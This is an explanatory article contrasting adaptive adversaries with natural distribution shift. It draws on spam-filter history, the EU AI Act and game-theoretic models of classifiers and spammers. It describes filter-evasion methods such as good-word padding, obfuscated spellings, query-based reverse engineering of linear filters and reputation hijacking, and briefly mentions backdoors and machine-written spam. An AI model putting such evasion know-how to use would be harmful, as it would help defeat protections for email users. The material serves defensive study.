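# Adaptive Adversaries and Natural Distribution Shift: Two Different Threats to Deployed Models

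## What separates an adaptive opponent from a changing environment?

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many are classifiers, which assign a label such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an input such as an email. Engineers fit a classifier to past cases, test it and then deploy it, and its labels then decide what happens to real emails, payments or files. Its accuracy often falls afterwards. The world may have changed for reasons unrelated to the model, or somebody may have studied the model and found a way to evade it. Accuracy over time can look identical in the two cases, but the remedies differ, and so does what anyone can reasonably promise about the model beforehand.

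Researchers mostly study adaptive opponents and changing environments separately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes one literature on natural, or non-adversarial, robustness, where a typical problem is that a hospital's new X-ray machine changes how its images look. Another literature, on adversarial robustness, deals with attackers who alter a few pixels of a picture so that the model misreads it.

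### What a test score estimates

Before deployment, engineers split their labelled cases in two. A learning algorithm uses the training set to choose a model, f. The test set, or held-out set, plays no part in that choice, and afterwards gives an estimate of how often f errs:

estimated error = (number of test cases where f(x) ≠ y) / n

Here x is the input, y is its true label and n is the number of test cases. For a spam filter, recall is often the more useful figure. It is the share of all spam that the filter catches. If the true recall is 90% and the test set holds 1,000 spam messages, the measured recall will be between about 88% and 92% in roughly 95% of tests.

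That calculation assumes that every case, in testing and in later use, is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. Statisticians call such cases "independent and identically distributed". A held-out score measures performance on P, so it also estimates future error if future cases come from P. If they come from a different distribution, sampling theory does not connect the score with future error, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of past performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a paper on testing classifiers against changing data, likewise points out that standard evaluation on static held-out sets assumes stationarity, meaning that the distribution does not change.

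### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The broadest name for a failure of that assumption is concept drift. Write P for the distribution before a change and P′ for the distribution after it. Concept drift, as Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the usual definition, is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

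P′(x, y) ≠ P(x, y)

Narrower terms specify which part of the distribution moves and which part stays fixed. Under covariate shift, different inputs turn up but the relation of input to label holds:

P′(x) ≠ P(x), while P′(y | x) = P(y | x)

Barboza and colleagues illustrate natural distribution shift with a car detector trained only on pictures of sunny days. Images taken in rain or snow look different from the training pictures, but what counts as a car stays the same.

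Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes change while each class keeps its own appearance:

P′(y) ≠ P(y), while P′(x | y) = P(x | y)

For medical diagnosis, the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming that the number of people who are ill can change while the symptoms of the illness stay the same, because diseases cause symptoms. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that the probability of a label given the input can still change. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 2% of patients have influenza, about 14% of those who cough have it, but when 20% of patients have it, the figure rises to about 67%. A model trained at the lower rate will then miss cases, even though the symptoms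 of influenza have not changed.

P(y | x) can also change directly, for instance when subscribers redefine what counts as spam and start reporting a newsletter they once wanted. Some writers use "concept drift" only for this case, but here it means any change in the joint distribution, whatever the cause.

For the present purpose, the weakness of all these definitions is that they describe how the data change but not why. It can even be unclear which definition applies, since under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), no one can tell label shift from covariate shift using the data alone. Barboza and colleagues argue that drifts with different causes can be indistinguishable in P(x, y) yet call for different responses. In one of their examples, severely ill hospital patients are both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover.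 If the mix of severity changes, the statistical link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works just as it did before. They propose sorting drift by the part of the causal process that changed. However, their definitions concern the variables that generate the data, and the deployed classifier is not one of them. An opponent who reacts to the classifier adds an arrow that their causal diagrams lack, from the model back to its own inputs.

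### The counterfactual test

Q(f) denotes the distribution of cases that will arrive in the next period if engineers deploy model f. A passive shift, also called natural distribution shift, is a change in the data that would have happened whichever model they deployed. Q(f) may differ from P, but Q(f) = Q(g) for any other model g they might have chosen. An adaptive adversary is an opponent who learns something about the deployed model and then chooses inputs to defeat it. With such an opponent, Q(f) and Q(g) differ because the inputs are partly a response to the model. Adversarial drift is the change over time that these responses cause.

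An analyst can therefore test any observed change by asking whether the data would have changed in the same way if a different model had been deployed. Spam about tax refunds increases during filing season whatever filter is in use. But a spammer who starts to misspell "refund" because the filter blocks the word would have no reason to do so if the filter looked only at the sender's address.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made this distinction early. It observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume that the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. The criticism also applies to methods that track concept drift, which let the distribution change over time but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself".

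The difference matters when engineers compare two candidate models. Under passive shift, future data may be hard to predict, but they don't depend on which model is deployed, so a fresh sample tests both models fairly. Against an adaptive adversary, future data depend on the deployed model. Data gathered while f is running come from Q(f), and a model g that does well on them may do badly once opponents adapt to g. More recent data don't solve this problem, because the data needed to evaluate g don't exist until somebody deploys it.

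An attack that Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) use to simulate opponents in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* shows how the dependence arises. The attacker has no inside knowledge and can only submit inputs and see the classifier's answers. Starting from one sample, the attacker tries variations at a growing distance from it and keeps those the classifier accepts as legitimate. The attacker then blends the accepted samples and adds small random changes to produce many varied attack inputs. To anyone monitoring the stream, this looks like concept drift, but the location of the new inputs depends on where f's boundary lies. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that the designer has some control over which drifts can occur, whereas nobody controls the weather.

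They give three features of adversarial drift. It changes only the malicious class, it depends on the deployed classifier, and it aims to defeat that classifier, so it counts only if performance drops. Dependence on the classifier restates the counterfactual test and is the most important of the three. A change confined to malicious cases is weak evidence, since spammers also take up new products for ordinary commercial reasons. The requirement that performance drop may be too narrow. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) had used the term earlier, and Baqazi's slides on that paper define it to include changes that make future evasion easier. For example, an opponent who spends a month sending harmless messages to build a good reputation causes no drop in performance during that month.

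A change can depend on the model without being hostile. People's tastes in films drift with a recommendation system's suggestions, for example, but nobody is attacking the system. Hostile change can also have causes other than the model. A criminal group may abandon a type of fraud because the police arrested the people who ran it. Malware authors who have never heard of a small vendor's detector may make it less accurate by rewriting their code to evade the market leader's antivirus product. For the small vendor this is passive shift, because the same files would have arrived whatever detector it ran. The shift can still do great damage, particularly if the two products learned from similar data and miss the same malware, but the vendor can retrain on the new files without provoking the next version.

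We can't observe what would have happened under the other condition, so applying the test to a real system requires indirect evidence. Probing traffic shortly before a change would point to an adversary, as would a change that appears only among customers running one version of the model. The same change under several unrelated models would suggest natural shift. Many real cases will involve both.

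### What the opponent wants, knows and can change

For passive shift, an engineer can ask which changes are plausible. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* requires tests of robustness to drift to use changes that the process behind the data could really produce, but allows tests of adversarial robustness to use inputs that no natural process would generate. Because an opponent isn't limited to plausible changes, security work sets the limits of a test with a threat model, a statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can change, and what resources it has. Without one, "robust to attack" has no definite meaning. The practice is about as old as the field. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues were already classifying attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, when spam filters and intrusion detectors were the main targets.

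The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a reference vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models such as classifiers, it distinguishes three goals: denying other people the use of the system (an availability breakdown), making it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), and extracting information about its training data or internals (a privacy compromise). For generative models, which produce text or images, it adds misuse, which includes getting around a developer's restrictions on harmful requests.

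Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real opponents know that much, but researchers assume it to examine the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and uses the same interface as ordinary users, often submitting queries and reading the results. Gray-box attackers know something in between, such as the architecture but not the numerical parameters. Vassilev and colleagues classify "adaptive attacks", in which the attacker knows which defences are in place, as white-box. An adaptive adversary in the sense used here can know much less. A spammer who sees only which messages reach a test account is still learning about the deployed model, which is enough to make the data depend on that model.

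The taxonomy also separates attacks by what the opponent can alter. Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that the model misjudges it. Poisoning means altering the data used to train or retrain the model. A backdoor attack needs both kinds of access. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear for systems that keep learning. If a filter retrains every week on messages that users have marked as spam or not spam, this week's inputs become next week's training data, and a sender with many fake accounts can evade the current filter while poisoning the next one.

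Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers only attacks, so it leaves out failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. It also doesn't sort attacks by cost, although in practice cost often determines whether an attack happens. Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between classifier and adversary as a game and penalized the adversary for every change, reasoning that a spammer will not disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling anything.

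### The same division in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or university applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. It requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the attacks that technical measures should address.

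Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones, and match them to non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. They also think the split is artificial. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act counts both accidental and deliberate threats as cybersecurity matters, and the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as proof of compliance with its own narrower requirement. The drafting history supports their complaint that the distinction is muddled. The Commission's 2020 white paper still listed resistance to attack under robustness, and the first official draft of the AI Act was the first to separate the two.

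Intent and dependence on the model are slightly different criteria, and the article contains a case that meets only the second. Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that continues to learn produces biased outputs that shape its later inputs. The shift is not passive, because those inputs depend on the model, but no one is attacking, so the drafters grouped feedback loops with errors and faults. In the reverse case, a criminal changes methods because of the police. The criminal has hostile intent but is not trying to exploit a vulnerability in this system, so paragraph 5 does not seem to cover this case.

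These requirements do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The amendment kept the wording of Article 15 but further separated cybersecurity from robustness to errors and faults. A system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, now counts as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but its provider must still show robustness by other means. The technical standards that should make either duty measurable are mostly missing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October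 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### An invented example

A hypothetical spam filter shows how differently the two threats act on the same weakness. The filter has 90% recall, so in an ordinary week, when 1,000 spammers send one message each, it stops 900. Its one defect is that it catches only half of the spam written in a way it has not seen before.

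Suppose a tenth of the spammers switch to a new product because the old one has stopped selling, whether or not the filter had been catching them. The filter stops 810 of the 900 who carry on as before and 50 of the 100 who switch. Recall falls from 90% to 86%.

Suppose instead that nobody changes product, but every blocked sender notices the failure, rewrites the message and sends it again. In terms of the threat model, these senders want delivery, know only whether a message arrived, can change the wording, and can try at least once more. The 100 senders whose messages got through have no reason to change anything. Of the 900 rewritten messages, half get past the filter, which leaves 450 senders blocked.

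| What the spammers do | Senders blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 900 |
| A tenth change topic for commercial reasons | 860 |
| All change topic for commercial reasons | 500 |
| Every blocked sender rewrites once | 450 |
| Those still blocked rewrite a second time | 225 |
| Those still blocked rewrite a third time | about 113 |

The row in which all the spammers change topic shows that a large enough passive shift can be nearly as damaging as one round of rewriting. The gap between 860 and 450 therefore comes mostly from how many senders change. But changes in commercial fashion don't tend to single out the messages that the filter catches, and after a complete change of topic the number of senders blocked stays at 500 until engineers retrain the filter. Spammers who rewrite do so because they were blocked, so their changes affect exactly the cases that the filter had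 been getting right, and the rewriting continues for as long as anyone is still blocked and willing to try. After k rounds of rewriting, the share of senders blocked is 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ.

Real figures would probably fall more slowly. The formula gives every rewrite an even chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, but messages that still fail after two attempts are probably hard to disguise. Rewriting also takes effort, and a sender will give up once another attempt costs more than a delivered message is likely to earn.

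## How did spammers respond to learned filters?

Spammers rewrote their messages in this way on a large scale once email services began to use filters that learn from examples. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that Microsoft trained its first such filter on email that 20 people had labelled by hand, and left it unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" stayed reliable signs of spam until filters became common. Spammers then worked out which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add.

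### How a naive Bayes filter adds up the evidence

Many early filters used a method called naive Bayes. The filter compares how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate email. It is "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent pieces of evidence, which they are not. That assumption lets the filter score a message with a simple sum, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), set out as follows:

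score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term depends only on the share of email that is spam. Each later term is the log-odds of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose half of all email is spam, so the first term is zero, and the filter blocks a message when its estimated probability of being spam is above 90%. That threshold is a score of 2.20 in natural logarithms. The word frequencies below are invented, and for simplicity the sum counts only words that are present.

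| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate email containing it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 2% | +2.30 |
| click | 30% | 6% | +1.61 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |
| thanks | 4% | 8% | −0.69 |

A message with only "free" and "click" scores 3.91, or odds of 50 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" and "thanks", the score falls to 1.61, or 5 to 1. That is a probability of 83%, which is too low for the filter to block the message. A human reader would still recognize the advertisement, but the filter adds up the word scores regardless of position, so innocent words anywhere in the message offset suspicious ones.

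### Ordinary change and disguise in the same stream

Most early research treated spam filtering as sorting a fixed collection of texts. Fawcett, in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering* (2003), argued that researchers should study filtering on a live stream of email, and described two separate reasons the stream changes.

Much of the change in spam had nothing to do with filters. Fawcett compared one person's weekly spam for 2002 with his own legitimate email and estimated that the share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. In the formula above, that moves the first term from 0.7 to 4.6, a change as large as the combined effect of "free" and "click". The range is rough because the mailboxes belonged to two different people, but one man's records for a single month also showed swings from 32% to 90%. Topics changed too. In April 2003 spammers advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" so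 heavily that the *New York Times* covered the campaign, but the words specific to it soon lost most of their value as evidence. The word "Christmas" surged late in the year. Messages asking for help to move money out of Nigeria declined quickly after police arrested the people responsible, although imitators continued to send similar ones.

Fawcett's other reason was the arms race between spammers and filters. Early spam had subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple filters could match. When filters began to scan message bodies too, spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible formatting code inside words. Some filters then removed the stray punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam, and spammers padded their messages with ordinary English words.

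Fawcett did not measure how much of the drift each cause produced. Under the counterfactual test, the disguises count as a reaction to filters, like the misspelled "refund" in the earlier example, but the playing cards do not.

### Which disguises disappeared

Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked individual spam tricks over time in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They ran about three years of archived spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter that checks each message against a long list of tests for particular features, and plotted how often each test matched each month. They called a feature extinct if it fell to nearly zero, and said it co-existed with the filter if it remained steadily present to the end. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), report that 48% of the 495 tests in that study showed extinction and 13% co-existence, while the rest followed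 no simple pattern. In their own replication, on 169,274 messages collected in South Africa, the figures were 51% and 31%. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own, which may explain the difference in co-existence.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) included the date on which a filter began to detect each trick, which the other two studies had not. They ran 2.2 million messages, received by unused "trap" addresses between 1998 and 2010, through six releases of SpamAssassin dating from 2002 to 2009. They could then compare how common a trick was before and after the release that first had a rule for it.

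| Feature of the message | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Forged Microsoft Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |

Most tricks became rarer after filters began detecting them. The new rules in each release matched the most spam around the time they came out and less in later years, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. The 2007 release did best of the six, recognizing more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but it recognized under 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers abandon a tactic when they notice that filters detect it.

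These figures probably overstate how much spammers reacted. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and anything that comes and goes is likely to be rarer a few years after its peak. A rule that matched advertisements for the Iraqi playing cards would have shown the same decline even if nobody was evading it. Some tricks, such as hiding words with formatting code, also began to decline before SpamAssassin had a rule for them. That decline began at the end of 2003 and the first rule came in June 2004, so something else, perhaps another filter, must have started it.

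Better evidence comes from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, where Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman compared two tricks for hiding words such as "free" from the filter while displaying them normally to the reader. One replaced letters with numerical codes, which is easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely do it. It appeared in 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 and had vanished by 2004, shortly after Microsoft and others began to detect it. The other split words with invisible formatting code, which spammers could do in many ways, some of them hard to detect. The share of spam using it rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. A general change in fashion would not explain why spammers abandoned the trick that had stopped working and made more use of the other, which still worked.

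Tricks persisted partly because SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and blocks a message only above a certain total, so a message can get through even when one of its tricks is detected. Some spammers also keep using old software. Even in 2010, the 2009 release was the best match for only about 60% of the spam, and Guerra and colleagues infer that a filter faces many opponents at different stages of development. They warn that a filter built only to catch the newest spam may let the old kind back in. Some tricks may also have persisted because they were hard to give up. Several of the features that became more common after detection are traces of botnets, networks of infected home computers that criminals control remotely. A spammer can easily stop writing in capitals, but to remove the trace of a home connection he would have to give up the computers he sends from.

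### What yes-or-no answers reveal

The archives show that spammers adapted, but not how much they needed to know about the filters to do so. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed an opponent with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, instead assumed a weaker opponent who can submit messages and learn only whether the filter blocks each one. They called this opponent's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

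The opponent starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and also has an ideal message, xᵃ, the advertisement he would send if there were no filter. Every departure from the ideal has a cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, such as whether a certain word is present, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it. Removing the product's name would have a higher cost than removing "the". The opponent wants the lowest-cost message that the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable in this sense if the opponent can always find that message, or one within a fixed factor of its cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

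They proved results for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. If the features are continuous quantities, the opponent can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes. If each feature is the presence or absence of a word and all changes cost the same, he can always find a message that costs at most twice the minimum. In the second case, working out whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The opponent succeeds without knowing this, because he needs only one low-cost message that passes the filter. Keeping a linear filter's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if outsiders can test messages against it.

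Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the simulated opponent changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and in the worst run it changed 50% more. The median run took between about 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list. The opponent failed to get started in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against a maximum entropy model. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy model chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible.

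Their companion study of "good word" attacks used the same source of email to measure the effect of adding innocent words to spam. An opponent with no access to the filter, who chose words by comparing public collections of text, needed 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. Test queries reduced these numbers to 29 and 9. Random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, apparently because so many spammers had already used them that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Both filters ran at a strict setting that also blocked 10% of legitimate email, although Lowd and Meek attribute part of that figure to users' labelling mistakes.

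The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary test email, but an opponent who could query the filters needed to add only a third as many words to get spam past it. An engineer who chose between the two by their test scores would therefore have picked the one that was easier to attack. Some of the maximum entropy filter's accuracy came from a few words with very large weights, and those were the most useful words for a spammer to add.

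Retraining helped a great deal. In a simulation, adding words to spam got between 63% and 87% of the messages that naive Bayes had been blocking past the filter, and nearly all of those that maximum entropy had been blocking. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on 5,000 messages that included disguised spam, both did about as well as before the attack. But the opponent in this test kept using the old word list, so the retrained filters faced a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

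### From the words to the sender

By the mid-2000s, some researchers had decided that spam defenses should not focus on the text of a message. In a Georgia Tech news release, the computer scientist Nick Feamster called content filtering a losing battle, because spammers can change their text more easily than engineers can build filters. Ramachandran and Feamster's *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006) instead examined properties such as the network addresses that messages come from. It traced these addresses for more than 10 million spam messages over 18 months.

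Many email services also blocked internet addresses on shared blacklists, most of which were updated hourly. Some spammers therefore bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour, then moved to another. Others rented infected home computers, in one case for $3 a month each. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) examined about 2 million messages from 2006 to 2009 and found that such computers were spreading across the range of internet addresses, which made it harder to block whole groups of neighbouring addresses.

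Authentication let filters judge something more stable, the domain a message comes from. Under systems such as DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a receiving server can check that a message really comes from the domain it names, the part of an address after the @ sign. This doesn't stop spam by itself. When Microsoft's Sender ID system appeared in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and authenticating them correctly. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman explain that authentication helps because a filter can build up a record of how a domain has behaved, and a spammer can't benefit from a bank's good record by forging its address. Since February 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders (for Gmail, those sending about 5,000 messages a day) to authenticate their email, offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep complaints low.

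Spammers usually responded to reputation-based filtering by exploiting someone else's good reputation. Microsoft's *Today is my six year mark* (2010), a post by one of the company's spam fighters, names "reputation hijacking", or sending spam through services such as Gmail and Hotmail, as one of the two big shifts of the previous six years. The tactic works because blocking all of Gmail would lose far too much legitimate email.

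Text filters improved too. In 2023 Google released RETVec, an encoder that turns each word into a list of numbers based on its characters, trained so that a word and its misspellings get similar numbers. Google reported that replacing Gmail's previous encoder with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%. RETVec makes misspellings such as "v.ia.g.ra" less useful to spammers, but it doesn't by itself counter their use of correctly spelled innocent words.

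Spammers can now use language models to generate innocent text at almost no cost. Lowd and Meek anticipated this in 2005, noting that a filter might spot a list of unrelated words but that a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into plausible sentences. The email security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025 was machine-written. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, the figure was 14%. These estimates cover only messages that Barracuda caught, so they indicate how widely spammers have adopted the tools but don't measure how well machine-written spam evades filters. Fluent, varied text should mostly weaken filters that look for clumsy wording or near-copies of known spam, and it doesn't affect checks on the sending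 domain.

### Reaction time and the cost of faking

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that some techniques worked well on a broad range of Hotmail's historical data, but that spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. By 2007 Microsoft could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour, and more than 100,000 volunteers a day were labelling email for the company. SpamAssassin's major releases came one or two years apart. Guerra and colleagues found that its developers seemed to write rules only for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, so a spammer who used an unusual method and sent a modest volume could go a long time before a rule targeted that method.

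Faster retraining shortens how long a disguise works, but a spammer who can easily find another will still do so. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million past a filter, but think even 10,000 would be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Large services are therefore the most attractive to probe, although they also see new attacks soonest. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman could not tell whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were just rotating through their tricks.

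How hard a feature is to fake matters as much as how quickly the filter learns it. Spammers can use a new word for free and rent a computer for a few dollars, but they need months to build a domain with a long record of wanted email, and sending spam from it starts to destroy that record. Hijacking someone else's account is easier, so the protection from checking a domain's record depends partly on how well other people guard their passwords.

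## What does game theory say about a classifier whose opponent replies?

If a spammer's next move depends on how the filter works and how much effort or money each trick takes, an engineer can try to calculate that move before deploying the filter. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where each player's best choice depends on what the other does. Dalvi and colleagues used it in 2004 to work out strategies for both the spammer and the filter when the filter uses naive Bayes, and many later models relax at least one of their assumptions.

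### The cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

Their game has a defender, who chooses a classifier C, and an adversary, who chooses a rule A for altering malicious messages. The rule turns an original message x into A(x). It leaves legitimate messages alone, because other people send those. Each player wants the highest average payoff:

defender's payoff = average of [u(C(A(x)), y) − m(x)]

adversary's payoff = average of [v(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

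Here u and v are what the outcome is worth to each player when a message with true label y receives the label C(A(x)). Measuring the features that the classifier uses loses the defender m(x), which is almost zero for email. The adversary loses W for the changes he makes. In the experiments, the adversary gained 20 for each delivered spam message and lost 1 for each word he added. The defender gained 1 for a correct label, lost 1 for a missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one.

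When the filter blocks a message, the adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum-cost camouflage. If the message scores above the threshold by some gap, and change i lowers the score by gᵢ at a cost of wᵢ, he solves:

minimize Σ wᵢ over the changes he makes, subject to Σ gᵢ ≥ gap

In the earlier naive Bayes example, a message with "free" and "click" scored 3.91, which is 1.71 above the threshold of 2.20. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 1.61, which is not quite enough, and adding "thanks" lowers it by another 0.69. If those are the only two words available, the spammer has to add both, at a cost of 2, and does so because delivery is worth 20. Finding the lowest-cost set of words is NP-hard in general, so it too has no known efficient method, but rounding the scores makes a good approximation fast. If every word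 costs the same, the spammer can start with the words that lower the score most.

The defender's best reply is to assume that the adversary does all this and to reinterpret the mail that arrives. Legitimate messages are as likely as before, but the probability of seeing message x′ as spam becomes:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the adversary would send as x′

A message that falls just under the threshold because it contains several innocent words now looks suspicious, since spammers would turn many kinds of blocked spam into messages like it. Other messages now look more innocent. If plain naive Bayes would block a message but two more words would have got it through, a competent spammer would have added them, so the sender is probably not a spammer.

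### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the results for the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail.

| What the adversary can do | Spam missed by plain naive Bayes, out of 481 | Spam missed by the adversary-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
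| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the adversary could add words, plain naive Bayes missed all the spam. The adversary-aware version did about as well as plain naive Bayes had done with no adversary, and it blocked no legitimate messages, while the plain version blocked two. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters more cautious but did not change the pattern.

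However, the experiment simulated an adversary who believed he was facing plain naive Bayes and never got to reply to the new filter. In the earlier notation, it measured the new filter g on Q(f), the spam written to defeat plain naive Bayes, and not on Q(g). *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) likewise describes the experiment as the first two steps of a longer exchange of best replies.

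Dalvi and colleagues also simulated drift without an adversary. They trained both filters on Ling-Spam and applied them to a different collection of 1,431 emails, whose legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. Both did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection itself. The change of collection therefore did little harm to naive Bayes, which 20 well-chosen words had made useless.

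The test probably overstates the contrast a little. Both sets of legitimate mail were specialized, and perhaps not very different from each other. The share of spam differed between the collections, but the experimenters ignored class proportions, which removed label shift from the test. Fawcett's records show large swings in the share of spam, which suggests that a real mailbox changes more than the test allowed.

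### Why the repeated game never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also had the two players respond to each other over repeated rounds. In each round, the adversary trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the current filter and worked out the best attack on that model. The defender then responded to the attack. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's payoff alternated between two values.

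The spammer's choice of words explains the cycle. Suppose he begins by adding "meeting" and "thanks". The next filter trains on spam full of these words, so it no longer counts them as signs of legitimate mail, and he switches to others. The filter after that trains on spam without "meeting" or "thanks", so it counts them as signs of legitimate mail again, and he goes back to them. Training on spam from several past rounds would probably dampen the cycle, since the data would include both sets of words. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman may have seen something similar at Hotmail, where they could not tell whether spammers were just rotating through their tricks.

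A stable outcome would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every alteration either carries a one-unit penalty or is impossible. But to calculate it, both players would need to know the probability of every possible message, and the calculation is intractable in more general versions of the game.

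### Committing to a filter first

Another approach is to fix the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other replies knowing that choice. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that this suits spam filtering, because spammers can test their messages on a filter that is already running. The defender should therefore choose the filter that will do best after the spammer's best reply to it:

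w* = the w that minimizes L(w, R(w))

Here w stands for the filter's weights, R(w) for the data that the spammer's best reply would produce, and L for the defender's loss. If several replies are equally good for the spammer, the defender assumes he will choose the one that makes her loss largest.

Brückner and Scheffer considered two alternatives. A defender could prepare for the most damaging attack, or she could play a Nash equilibrium of a game in which both sides move at once. The first is too pessimistic when the opponent wants profit and doesn't care about the filter's error rate as such. The second is safe only if the equilibrium is unique, the opponent plays it too, and he knows nothing about the filter when he chooses. The last condition fails if he can send test messages.

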